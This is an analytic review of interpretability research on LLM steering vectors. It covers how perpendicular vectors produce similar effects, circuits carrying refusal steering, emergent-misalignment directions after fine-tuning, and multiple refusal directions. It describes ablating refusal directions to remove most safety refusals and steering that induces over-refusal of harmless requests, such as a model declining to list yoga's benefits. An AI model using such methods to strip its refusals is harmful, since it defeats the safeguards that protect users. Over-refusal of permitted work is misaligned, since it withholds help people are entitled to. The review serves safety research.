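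The paper also reports steering with v⊥ alone, which does test a replacement. These random vectors reached between 95.6% and 101.5% of the score under v. Taken at face value, almost any direction would make text as formal as the formality vector does, and also as polite as the politeness vector does and as funny as the humour vector does. A likelier explanation is that v hardly moves the scores. The percentages appear to be ratios of the scores themselves, so they include whatever score the model gets without steering. Let s₀ be the unsteered score. The share of v's effect that v⊥ reproduces is

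[s(v⊥) − s₀] / [s(v) − s₀]

If s₀ were 0.90, and v raised the score to 0.92 while v⊥ left it at 0.90, the reported ratio would be 98% but the share of the effect would be zero. The paper plots the unsteered score for formality but doesn't give its value. It attributes some of its results to scores close to the top of the scale. If random vectors also produce scores near the top, the formality, politeness and humour vectors have little room to show an effect of their own.

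In a further experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted and tested vectors in four kinds of context: standard prompts, new topics, new genres and safety-related prompts. With three traits and two models, this gave 24 comparisons between v and v + v⊥. Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, so every comparison exceeded the paper's own 0.2 threshold for equivalence. The paper's text reports a mean of 0.35, with 88% of the values below 0.5, but the tabulated values have a mean of 0.37, with 17 of the 24 (71%) below 0.5. Most of these differences are still modest, but they count against the conclusion that the equivalence is robust across contexts.

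The earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also named four conditions that could restore a unique answer: statistically independent traits, sparse vectors, data from several environments, and consistency across layers. These conditions add information beyond the output at one layer. The sparsity condition, for example, would select (1, 0, 0) over both u and w, but only because the example's coordinates happen to line up with what later layers use, which a model's coordinates may not do.

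### Measured sensitivity to different directions

Finding out what later layers ignore requires measuring how they respond, because the variance of the activations doesn't show which components affect the output. In the three-dimensional example, the activations could vary mostly along the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output. Ranking the coordinates by variance would then put it first.

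Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured the response directly in four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They used a version of G that takes the model's next-token probabilities p into account:

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

With this G, vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes that v causes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, as it should, because it leaves all the probabilities the same. Changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The weighted cosine becomes the correlation between the logit changes that two vectors cause.

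For small interventions, the KL divergence between the original and the steered probabilities is

KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv

Shafran and Geva checked this formula on 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted values closely followed the measured ones. This supports using a local approximation for random directions. It is weaker evidence for using one for long vectors trained to have a large effect, such as the code vectors, whose averages did not behave linearly.

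They summarised the spectrum of G by its effective dimension. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of G, which measure sensitivity along d perpendicular directions, the effective dimension is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this formula gives k. The measured values are around 1% of the width.

| Model | Width | Median effective dimension | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
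| Gemma-2-9B | 3584 | 24.8 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4096 | 47.2 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4096 | 30.1 | 0.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3584 | 23.3 | 0.7% |

The effective dimension rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. A vector added in an early layer can therefore have more components that have little effect on the output.

When the effective dimension is low, the other directions can still lie outside the null space. Suppose that 25 of 3584 eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest equal 0.001. The effective dimension is then 33, although no eigenvalue is zero. A vector in a weak direction would have to be about 32 times as long as one in a strong direction to change the output as much. These measurements support the approximate form of the null-space argument, in which most directions have weak effects, but they do not show whether any direction has no effect at all.

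They also suggest that ordinary steering vectors consist mostly of weak components. Shafran and Geva built difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts, and these changed the output 1.9 times as much as random vectors of equal length. In a simplified picture where all of the sensitivity lies in a few equally strong directions, as many as the effective dimension, a vector made up only of those directions would change the output 9 to 12 times as much as a random one. A difference-in-means vector would then have only about 2–4% of its squared length in those directions, so the ordinary cosine between two such vectors would mostly compare components that hardly affect the output at that point in the text.

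The weighted cosine would correct for this, but neither Shafran and Geva nor Venkatesh and Kurapath computed it for two steering vectors with the same behavioural effect. Until someone does, the sensitivity measurements show only that the linear explanation could account for a nearly perpendicular pair.

### Sensitivity in different contexts

The directions that matter also change with context. For each of several contexts, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that most efficiently raises the probability of words associated with a concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more similar, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

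Those low cosines could come from components that have little effect. Shafran and Geva therefore took the best direction from one context and measured how well it promoted the concept in another, using the correlation between the logit changes it caused and the concept's words. In early layers, this correlation was less than a tenth of that for the second context's own best direction. In later layers, it was at most 0.4 times as large. So these directions differ in their effects as well as in their geometry.

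This makes a null space common to all prompts less likely. If each context had 40 strong directions unrelated to those of other contexts, 103 contexts would cover all 4096 dimensions. Real contexts presumably share some directions, so it would take more of them. But a component that has no effect on one prompt may well affect another, and a steering vector normally acts on every token of every prompt.

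A strong effect on the output is also not necessarily the intended one. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token associated with a concept and a 0 for every other token. To first order, v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where σ is the standard deviation and corr the correlation, both weighted by the next-token probabilities. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. The first is the sensitivity discussed above. The second is small when the concept's tokens are all very unlikely in the context, and the third shows whether the change favours them.

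Shafran and Geva added a vector for "green" at different tokens in a prompt that gives the colours of two boxes and then asks for the colour of one. The output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the final token as to changes at earlier ones. But alignment was 0.14 at the final token, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green", and steering at the earlier word had 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability of the answer "green". Across 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering on a concept by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept.

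Responsiveness gives another reason why unrelated vectors can produce similar text. The context leaves only a limited set of fluent continuations, so two unrelated vectors may favour some of the same ones. While the steered text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% in the context, and the pattern was similar for concept vectors and random vectors. Agreement between the outputs of two steering vectors should therefore be compared with agreement between the outputs of random vectors that have similarly large effects.

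Despite the variation between contexts, some directions are useful in many of them. Shafran and Geva averaged G over the training texts for each concept and kept the 128 directions with the highest sensitivity. They then trained linear probes (classifiers that detect a concept from the activation) on only those directions. Detection accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%. When they used the probes as steering vectors, the median combined score for concept expression and fluency rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

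Much of an unrestricted probe is evidently unnecessary for steering. But if the unnecessary part had no effect, removing it would not have improved the results, because Shafran and Geva chose the best strength for each probe and could have compensated for the wasted length. Some of it may interfere with steering at the strengths that an unrestricted probe needs. Alternatively, since they trained the restricted probes from scratch instead of trimming the old ones, training may have found a better direction within the 128.

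## Different vectors that lead into the same later computation

Dissimilar vectors can have the same effect because the parts in which they differ don't affect later layers. Later layers could also respond to all of each vector and still turn both into similar changes.

Take u = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0), and suppose that a later MLP adds five times the sum of the first two coordinates to the third. After that MLP, the vectors have changed the activation by

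Δ(u) = (1, 0, 5) and Δ(w) = (0, 1, 5)

The vectors u and w are perpendicular, but the changes they produce have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96. If the output depends only on the third coordinate, u and w have the same effect on it, even though they differ in two coordinates and the MLP responds to both.

The null-space description still fits this case, because in the linear approximation any two vectors with the same effect on the output satisfy J(u − w) = 0, whatever computation produces that effect. Here the difference is (1, −1, 0), and it has no effect because the contributions of its two nonzero coordinates cancel in the MLP's result. To tell the two accounts apart, we have to compare how components between the steering layer and the output respond to each vector. If the vectors share the only part that affects the output, the same components should respond to both in the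 same way from the start, whereas if the vectors lead into the same computation only later, the early responses should differ and the later ones should agree.

### Changes that become more similar with depth

The two perpendicular MELBO vectors that stopped a model from refusing are a small example. They changed a later layer in much more similar ways than the average pair of vectors in the same run did. This check led to a suggestion to search for varied behaviours by penalising similar changes in the later layer, instead of requiring perpendicular vectors. If perpendicular vectors behave alike because their effects converge, such a search should return fewer duplicates.

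The reasoning vectors of Sinii and colleagues give more detailed evidence. They also trained a separate vector at every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding only correct answers, not similar activations. The layer-10 vector brought average maths accuracy to 37.2% and the layer-19 vector to 38.4%. As the layer-10 vector's effect passed through the model, the change it caused had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, but only 0.09 with the one trained at layer 19. By the end of the model, the average changes caused by steering at any two layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, except in pairs that included the last layer.

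The 0.09 is lower partly because it is an average over individual tokens, whose changes scatter around their mean, while the 0.75 compares the means. At layer 19, the changes at individual tokens had an average cosine of 0.49 with their mean, so the mean change has a cosine of about 0.09/0.49, or 0.18, with the layer-19 vector. The rise from 0.18 to at least 0.75 is still large.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. If so, most of those mechanisms change the final activation in much the same way. Without the same measurement for random vectors, we can't tell how much of this similarity is specific to reasoning, because the last layers may turn many kinds of disturbance towards a common direction.

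### Tracing steering through whole responses

A high cosine in a late layer shows that two paths have merged, but not which components they went through. Cheng and colleagues traced those components for three refusal vectors. The first is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. They trained the second to make chosen example responses more likely, and the third to make those responses more likely relative to contrasting ones. All three act at the same layer of a given model. They aren't fully independent, because the model generated some of the training responses while steered by the difference-in-means vector.

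The tracing method builds on activation patching, in which researchers run a model twice, copy one activation from one run into the other and measure how far the output moves. They usually use two prompts that differ in one detail, and look at a single predicted token. Cheng and colleagues instead compared the model with and without steering on the same text, and extended the method to whole responses:

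1. Generate a response with steering, and feed it to both the steered and the unsteered model.
2. At each position, find the token that each model considers most likely, and skip the position if they agree.
3. Where they disagree, score every connection between components by how far it moves the logit difference m towards the steered model's token.
4. Average the scores over positions and responses, and build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

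They also ran the procedure on unsteered responses, in which case the scores measure movement away from the steered behaviour.

Copying activations one connection at a time would take too many runs, since Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 connections after the steering layer. Cheng and colleagues therefore estimated the scores from gradients. For a connection from component a to component b,

score = (a_steered − a_unsteered) · (1/10) Σ ∂m/∂b

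Here a is the first component's output and b is the second component's input. The sum is over ten gradients, taken with the vector at one tenth of its strength, two tenths, and so on up to full strength. A single gradient describes only the response to a small change, and averaging over strengths partly corrects for this.

To test a circuit, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They measured how much of the effect remained, which they call faithfulness:

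faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(unsteered)] / [m(steered) − m(unsteered)]

A circuit that carries the whole effect scores 1. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85, and the averaged vector's circuits reached it with about 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B (900 of 8,790), 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B. The connections left out of each circuit carried almost none of the effect by themselves.

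### Circuit overlap and the swap test

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues then compared the circuits of all three vectors in pairs. Around 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. For circuits chosen at random, the expected overlap equals the larger circuit's share of all connections, which was at most 14.5% at the sizes they compared.

Two circuits can share most of their connections and still differ in the few that matter for steering. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector while letting only another vector's circuit carry the change. Every combination kept most of the steering effect, while random circuits twice as large kept less than 10%.

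The random circuits are a weak control because they would fail for nearly any behaviour, whether or not refusal has a circuit of its own. An effect that passes along several connections in a row survives only if the circuit contains all of them. A random fifth of the connections has a 4% chance of containing a given two-step path and a 0.8% chance of containing a given three-step path.

Circuits for unrelated behaviours make a harder comparison, because they can also overlap heavily. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used the same gradient method to extract circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They used five models, among them versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of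 0.56, which for circuits of equal size corresponds to a 72% overlap on Cheng and colleagues' measure.

The shared components were also not task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the gap was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. So whether two behaviours appear to share a circuit depends heavily on the size of the units used to build the circuits.

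Cheng and colleagues' circuits are made of connections, which are finer units than whole components. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 attention heads and MLPs, compared with 8,790 connections after the steering layer, so a 90% overlap is more informative when measured in connections. The shared circuit could still be a general route by which any vector added at that layer reaches the output. Running the swap test with the circuit of a vector for another behaviour, such as formality, would show how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal.

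Two steering vectors can also send different information through the same circuit. Each connection carries a vector with thousands of entries, and the two steering vectors can change those entries differently.

### What attention heads copy

An attention head does two things. It decides how much weight to give each earlier token, and it copies information from those tokens into the current one. If aⱼ is the weight on token j and W the matrix that transforms what the head copies, the head's output is

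Σ aⱼ hⱼW

The weights add up to 1. If we add a steering vector s to the activation at every token and leave the weights alone, the output becomes

Σ aⱼ(hⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼhⱼW + sW

The head adds sW to the current token regardless of which tokens it attends to, so steering can work through attention without changing where any head attends. In a real model, the normalisation before each block rescales the sW term by an amount that varies between tokens.

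To check whether it does, Cheng and colleagues froze parts of the computation at their unsteered values while steering with the averaged vector. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the steered model still answered, so a low figure means the refusal steering worked. The last column averages these results with those from the same tests on harmful prompts.

| Change to the steered model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss of steering effect (points) |
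|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Attention weights frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% | 8.83 |
| Copied values frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% | 64.00 |
| Only the sW terms removed | 35% | 89% | 19% | 47.00 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 29% | 53% | 62% | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights weakened the steering effect only slightly, while freezing the copied values removed most of it, and nearly all of it in Llama on harmless prompts. Removing only the sW terms reduced it almost three quarters as much as freezing the copied values did, so most of the effect on those values comes from heads copying the steering vector directly. The MLPs matter about as much as the sW terms, but Cheng and colleagues did not investigate what happens inside them. They ran these tests only on the averaged vector, so the results for the trained vectors could differ.

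Attention weights may also play a small role in behaviours other than refusal. Sinii and colleagues took their maths vector for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it to separate parts of the final block. Adding it to the inputs that determine any one head's attention weights made little difference to accuracy. Adding it just before the MLP preserved more than half of the accuracy gain, and adding it to the values copied by one particular head accounted for the rest. But in both studies the vector acts on many tokens, and the derivation above depends on that. If s were added at a single token, its contribution would be proportional to the attention weight on that token, so attention weights would matter much more.

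The term sW can also be used to compare what different vectors send through the same head. Cheng and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into logits, and listed the tokens it most promotes. In one head of Gemma 2 2B, all three vectors promoted words similar to "forbidden". In a later head, the averaged and preference-trained vectors promoted words related to harm, but the top 100 tokens for the likelihood-trained vector included no such words. The three vectors evidently have similar effects in some heads and different effects in others. The raw likelihood-trained vector promoted no recognisable refusal words, although its sW terms did, so a vector that looks meaningless at the steering layer can become interpretable once a head has transformed it.

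Each W also discards most directions, because a head first compresses the activation to a much smaller width. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still give the same sW. In this respect, the null-space account and the convergence account describe the same process at different scales. Each component discards part of its input, and the paths merge in components that respond to both vectors.

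### The shared subset of dimensions

Cheng and colleagues set entries in these refusal vectors to zero if the average gradient of the logit difference with respect to them was below a threshold. Steering kept most of its effect with about 85% of the entries at zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. When they chose the entries at random, steering kept most of its effect only until about 40% were at zero. The remaining entries in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that the methods converge on a small shared subspace.

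That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The gradient measures how sensitive the later layers are to each entry and gives little information about the vector. If the model were linear, the gradient would be the same for all three vectors on the same text and tokens. The test would then keep identical entries in each, even if the vectors had nothing else in common. The cosine between the vectors on the entries they all keep would be better evidence. A value close to 1 would support a shared component hidden by many unimportant entries. Cheng and colleagues did not report cosines for the reduced vectors because they consider the measure less informative for vectors that are mostly zeros.

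These experiments show that one circuit can carry the effect of all three vectors, but they are weaker evidence that separate paths merge. Two circuits that share 90% of their connections have little room for long separate paths near the start. The original vectors also have cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, well above the range for random pairs, so the shared circuit may be responding to a component that the vectors have in common.

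The evidence also covers only one behaviour and one steering layer per model. Refusal directions extracted for different categories of request might act through other later computations, and so might vectors added at other layers.

### A rank-1 adapter and a misalignment direction

Fine-tuning supplies a pair that is much closer to perpendicular. The most common cheap form of fine-tuning, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter alongside them. An adapter of rank 1 changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are trained vectors, so for an input x it adds

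(a·x) b

to the output. The direction is always b, and only the strength depends on the input. Such an adapter is a steering vector with a variable strength. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes adapters that behave in this way. Across 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, the vectors that an adapter added almost always had pairwise cosines close to 1 or −1.

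*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), compares the vector written by a rank-1 adapter with the difference-in-means direction for misalignment. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. According to Nadaf, who reviews the paper's results, the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.04. At a width of 5120, that is 2.9 standard deviations above the average for random pairs. The overlap is probably not accidental, but it accounts for less than 0.2% of either vector's squared length.

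The changes the two vectors caused became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. This is partial convergence at most, because a cosine similarity of 0.42 leaves 82% of the squared length of either change unexplained by the other.

Two removal experiments by Soligo and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they removed the difference-in-means direction from the adapter's own output, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 13%. The rest of the adapter's vector, which was exactly perpendicular to that direction, still produced about three quarters of the misalignment. In the second, they removed the layer-24 direction from a fine-tuned model's activations. Misalignment fell from 17% to 0.25% when they removed the direction at every layer, and to 4% when they removed it only at layer 24.

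The adapter barely writes the misalignment direction, yet the misaligned behaviour depends on that direction being in the activations. The most likely explanation is that later layers produce it in response to the adapter's vector. This would also explain why removing the direction at a single layer is less effective, since later layers could write it again. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues also concluded that the adapter needs this direction to cause misalignment downstream. This is a better example of convergence than the refusal vectors, because a shared component along the difference-in-means direction can't explain what the adapter does after that component is removed.

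Models fine-tuned on different bad data also end up with similar directions. Soligo and colleagues found cosines above 0.8 between them in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Nadaf measured a cosine of 0.90 between separately trained models, compared with the 0.11 baseline mentioned earlier. However, Soligo and colleagues' models all started from the same checkpoint, so the similarity may reflect structure already in the original model.

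### Attention heads shared by three fine-tuned models

Different components could still produce similar directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each model, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the layer-23 activation towards the misalignment direction.

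They ranked the 368 heads in the earlier layers of each model and kept the top five. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. Random rankings would give an average of about 0.001 shared heads, or about 0.01 if we count only the six layers that contain all the selected heads. Some agreement was likely anyway, because the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, defined the direction in every model.

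Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five selected heads with those of the same heads in the original model while the fine-tuned model answered nine other prompts 16 times. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
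|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the random sets did. The effect was weakest in the medical model, where the 95% interval for the difference from the random average runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The answers remained coherent, and the number of correct answers to 30 simple maths questions changed by at most one. General damage is a less likely explanation than it would be if Haseeb and Tahir had removed the heads, because the replaced heads kept working as they do in the original model.

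They also swapped the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. For this test, they used the model's preference S for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token. If S_base is the preference after replacing the three heads with the original model's, the share of their effect that another model's heads restore is

(S_donor − S_base) / (S_target − S_base)

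A value of 1 means that the donor's heads restore as much of the effect as the target's own heads. Heads from the medical model restored 0.59 of the effect in the financial model and 0.83 in the sports model. The other four swaps restored between 0.98 and 1.19. These averages cover at most nine prompts, and individual values range from 0.02 to 2.73.

The swaps show that the heads carry partly interchangeable information, but not that the information concerns misalignment. Fine-tuning on any kind of advice might change these heads in a similar way. Haseeb and Tahir could have tested this by using their model trained on harmless medical advice as a donor, but they report no such swap. A head's output also depends on what fine-tuning changed in earlier layers. The three heads may have changed in similar ways during training, or they may have hardly changed and produce similar outputs despite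 different changes in the earlier layers.

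## Many refusal directions, one refusal rate

Interventions that produce the same refusal rate might not have the same effect, although the explanations so far assume they do. The rate measures only how many answers are refusals, so vectors with quite different effects can get the same score.

### The 2024 single-direction claim

Much of the work on refusal directions starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared many difference-in-means vectors between harmful and harmless requests and kept the one that was best at reducing refusals of harmful requests when ablated and causing refusals of harmless ones when added. With its vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and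 potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also called the work an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. The paper's title suggests the stronger claim that all of a model's refusals depend on one direction. The experiments could not show this because the researchers looked for one effective direction per model and used only harmful requests to find it.

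### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also turn down requests that are perfectly safe, for instance because the request is incomplete or needs abilities they lack. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, taken from four public datasets:

- Six categories concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
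- Two concern the model's limits: requests for unsupported abilities, and requests that treat the model as a human.
- Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer.
- One comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe.

Each direction is a difference in means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. For every category except XSTest, the harmless prompts came from the same pool. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

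In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, with an average of 0.55 over all 55 pairs and a maximum of 0.92. Only two pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, and the closest to perpendicular is XSTest and incomplete requests, at −0.06. Estimation error can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.97. The directions form two groups, one with XSTest and the six safety categories and the other with the remaining four.

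### Agreement at the ceiling

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In 31 of 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 88% of the harmful prompts and at least 85% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal. Both exceptions involve the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on Llama and led Qwen to refuse only about half of each set.

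Accuracy was between 47.5% and 53.5% throughout, but this says little. If R is the share of harmful prompts refused and O the share of harmless prompts refused, then

accuracy = (R + 1 − O) / 2

which is 50% whenever R and O are equal. Qwen steered towards incomplete-request refusals had R = 50% and O = 47%. Gemma steered towards refusals of human-like requests had R = 100% and O = 97%. Both have an accuracy of 51.5%.

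The refusal rates are more informative, but they are close to their maximum. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified transformer that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases. Suppose that refusal rates follow such a curve, with α as the strength:

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − m)/10))

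Here m is the strength α at which the model refuses half of the prompts. If one direction has m = 20 and another has m = 60, their refusal rates at α = 40 are 88% and 12%. At α = 100 the rates are above 99.9% and 98%, which would be hard to tell apart in a test with 100 prompts.

An appendix by Joad and colleagues gives results for Gemma at four strengths, and the directions do differ in the middle of the range.

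| Strength | Harmful prompts refused, all 11 directions | Harmless prompts refused, all 11 directions | Harmless refused, XSTest direction | Harmless refused, incomplete-request direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 24% | 20% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 65% | 38% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 96% | 47% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 98% | 88% |

The main results for Gemma use a strength of 100. The last two columns show the nearly perpendicular pair. At strength 60, one of these directions makes Gemma refuse twice as many harmless prompts as the other, which weakens the pair as an example of different directions with the same effect. Refusals of harmful prompts are already near the ceiling at strength 10, so they are of little use for comparing the directions at any of these strengths.

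Interpolating between the rows gives a rough estimate of the strength at which Gemma refuses half of the harmless prompts. The estimates are between 18 and 26 for XSTest and the six safety directions, and between 40 and 63 for the other four. They are comparable because all the directions have the same length before scaling.

The directions may still act as a single knob in the narrower sense that they offer much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but at different strengths. Six of the directions made Gemma refuse between 65% and 71% of harmless prompts at one of the tested strengths, and at those strengths it refused 95% to 100% of harmful ones. A set of harmful prompts that Gemma refuses less often would test this better.

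*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing the effect of one steering direction in ordinary chats and in agents that use tools. The steering strength needed to reach half the maximum effect was higher for agents than for chats in one model, and lower in another. But at certain strengths, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was almost the same in both models, at 1.00 and 1.04. Pinto recommends comparing the half-maximum strengths instead, which requires measuring the whole curve of effect against strength.

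The other two models provide less evidence. The detailed results for Llama stop at a strength of 1, where it refused 46–60% of harmful prompts and 30–34% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The main results use a strength of 2.5, and the directions could differ most between 1 and 2.5. The refusal rates without steering are also uncertain. Joad and colleagues state that the unsteered models refuse half of each set by construction, but their table for Llama gives 44% and 26%. A 50% baseline doesn't fit Gemma either, because it would mean that adding a refusal direction at strength 10 roughly halved refusals of harmless prompts.

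### What the refusals say

Even when the refusal rates match, the content of the refusals depends on the direction used. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for human-like requests, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand the question. With each of several safety directions, it condemned the theft.

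To measure this, Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reason given in each answer to 25 harmful prompts per direction. The unsteered model refuses all of these prompts. In Gemma, every answer cited the model's limits when steered with the directions for human-like and unsupported requests. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of answers treated the prompt as unclear, and with each safety direction, most answers cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Qwen, for example, the direction for human-like requests mostly produced safety-based refusals.

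The directions could reflect the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing them. Joad and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the directions and steered Gemma with them. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing its limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites increased the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 answers, and two did not increase it at all. With one clear success in six, the test gives limited support to the claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusal.

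*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) shows more clearly that wording can change while the refusal rate stays high. It used ten prompts asking Gemma 2 9B about its own instructions, which the model normally refuses by describing itself as a language model. Adding a harmful-minus-neutral direction increased safety-related words and phrases from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. The refusal rate stayed above 80%. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were counted as safety-related. The effect was smaller in reverse, when adding a self-reference direction to harmful prompts raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8.

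Whether an answer counts as a refusal depends on the classifier. In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova removed features associated with self-reference. The refusal rate on questions about the model's instructions fell from 100% to 35% according to a classifier based on typical phrases, but a language-model judge classified 90% of the answers as still refusing or deflecting the question. The intervention had mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers.

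Joad and colleagues identified refusals with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise them. It matched the human label on 96% of the answers that three annotators agreed about. On the rest, it sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals, including a reply that asked for more detail before recommending a place to take a friend for dinner. The refusal rates for directions that make a model say it doesn't understand may therefore include answers that many people would not call refusals.

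A refusal rate also doesn't show which prompts a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using biology research prompts, found that models with similar rates can have different patterns of refusal. Anthropic's models tended to answer the prompts that DeepSeek R1 refused, and vice versa. In deployed systems, the rate may also include refusals that don't come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one set of harmless prompts, a separate classifier run by the provider caused 74% of the refusals attributed to Opus 5.

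### Removing the directions

Ablation reveals differences that strong steering hides. Joad and colleagues pooled previously refused prompts from all the categories, removed one direction at a time, and measured how many of those prompts the model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single category, median of 11 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Single category, most effective | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
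| Mixed categories, as reported in the main results | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Sample of all 11 categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Most single-category directions had little effect, especially in Gemma. Joad and colleagues report that a direction built from all 11 categories removed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, and they infer from this contrast that the categories share a common core. But their appendix gives those figures for other directions. The Llama and Gemma figures belong to the best of five samples chosen by a stricter filter, and the Qwen figure belongs to a direction built from a single dataset. Plain samples of all 11 categories gave the much lower averages in the last row. That average is higher than the result for the most effective single category only in Gemma.

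How well a direction works depends on more than the category. In Gemma, two directions built from the same dataset removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. Some directions hardly worked even on their own category, so poor transfer between categories doesn't explain every weak result.

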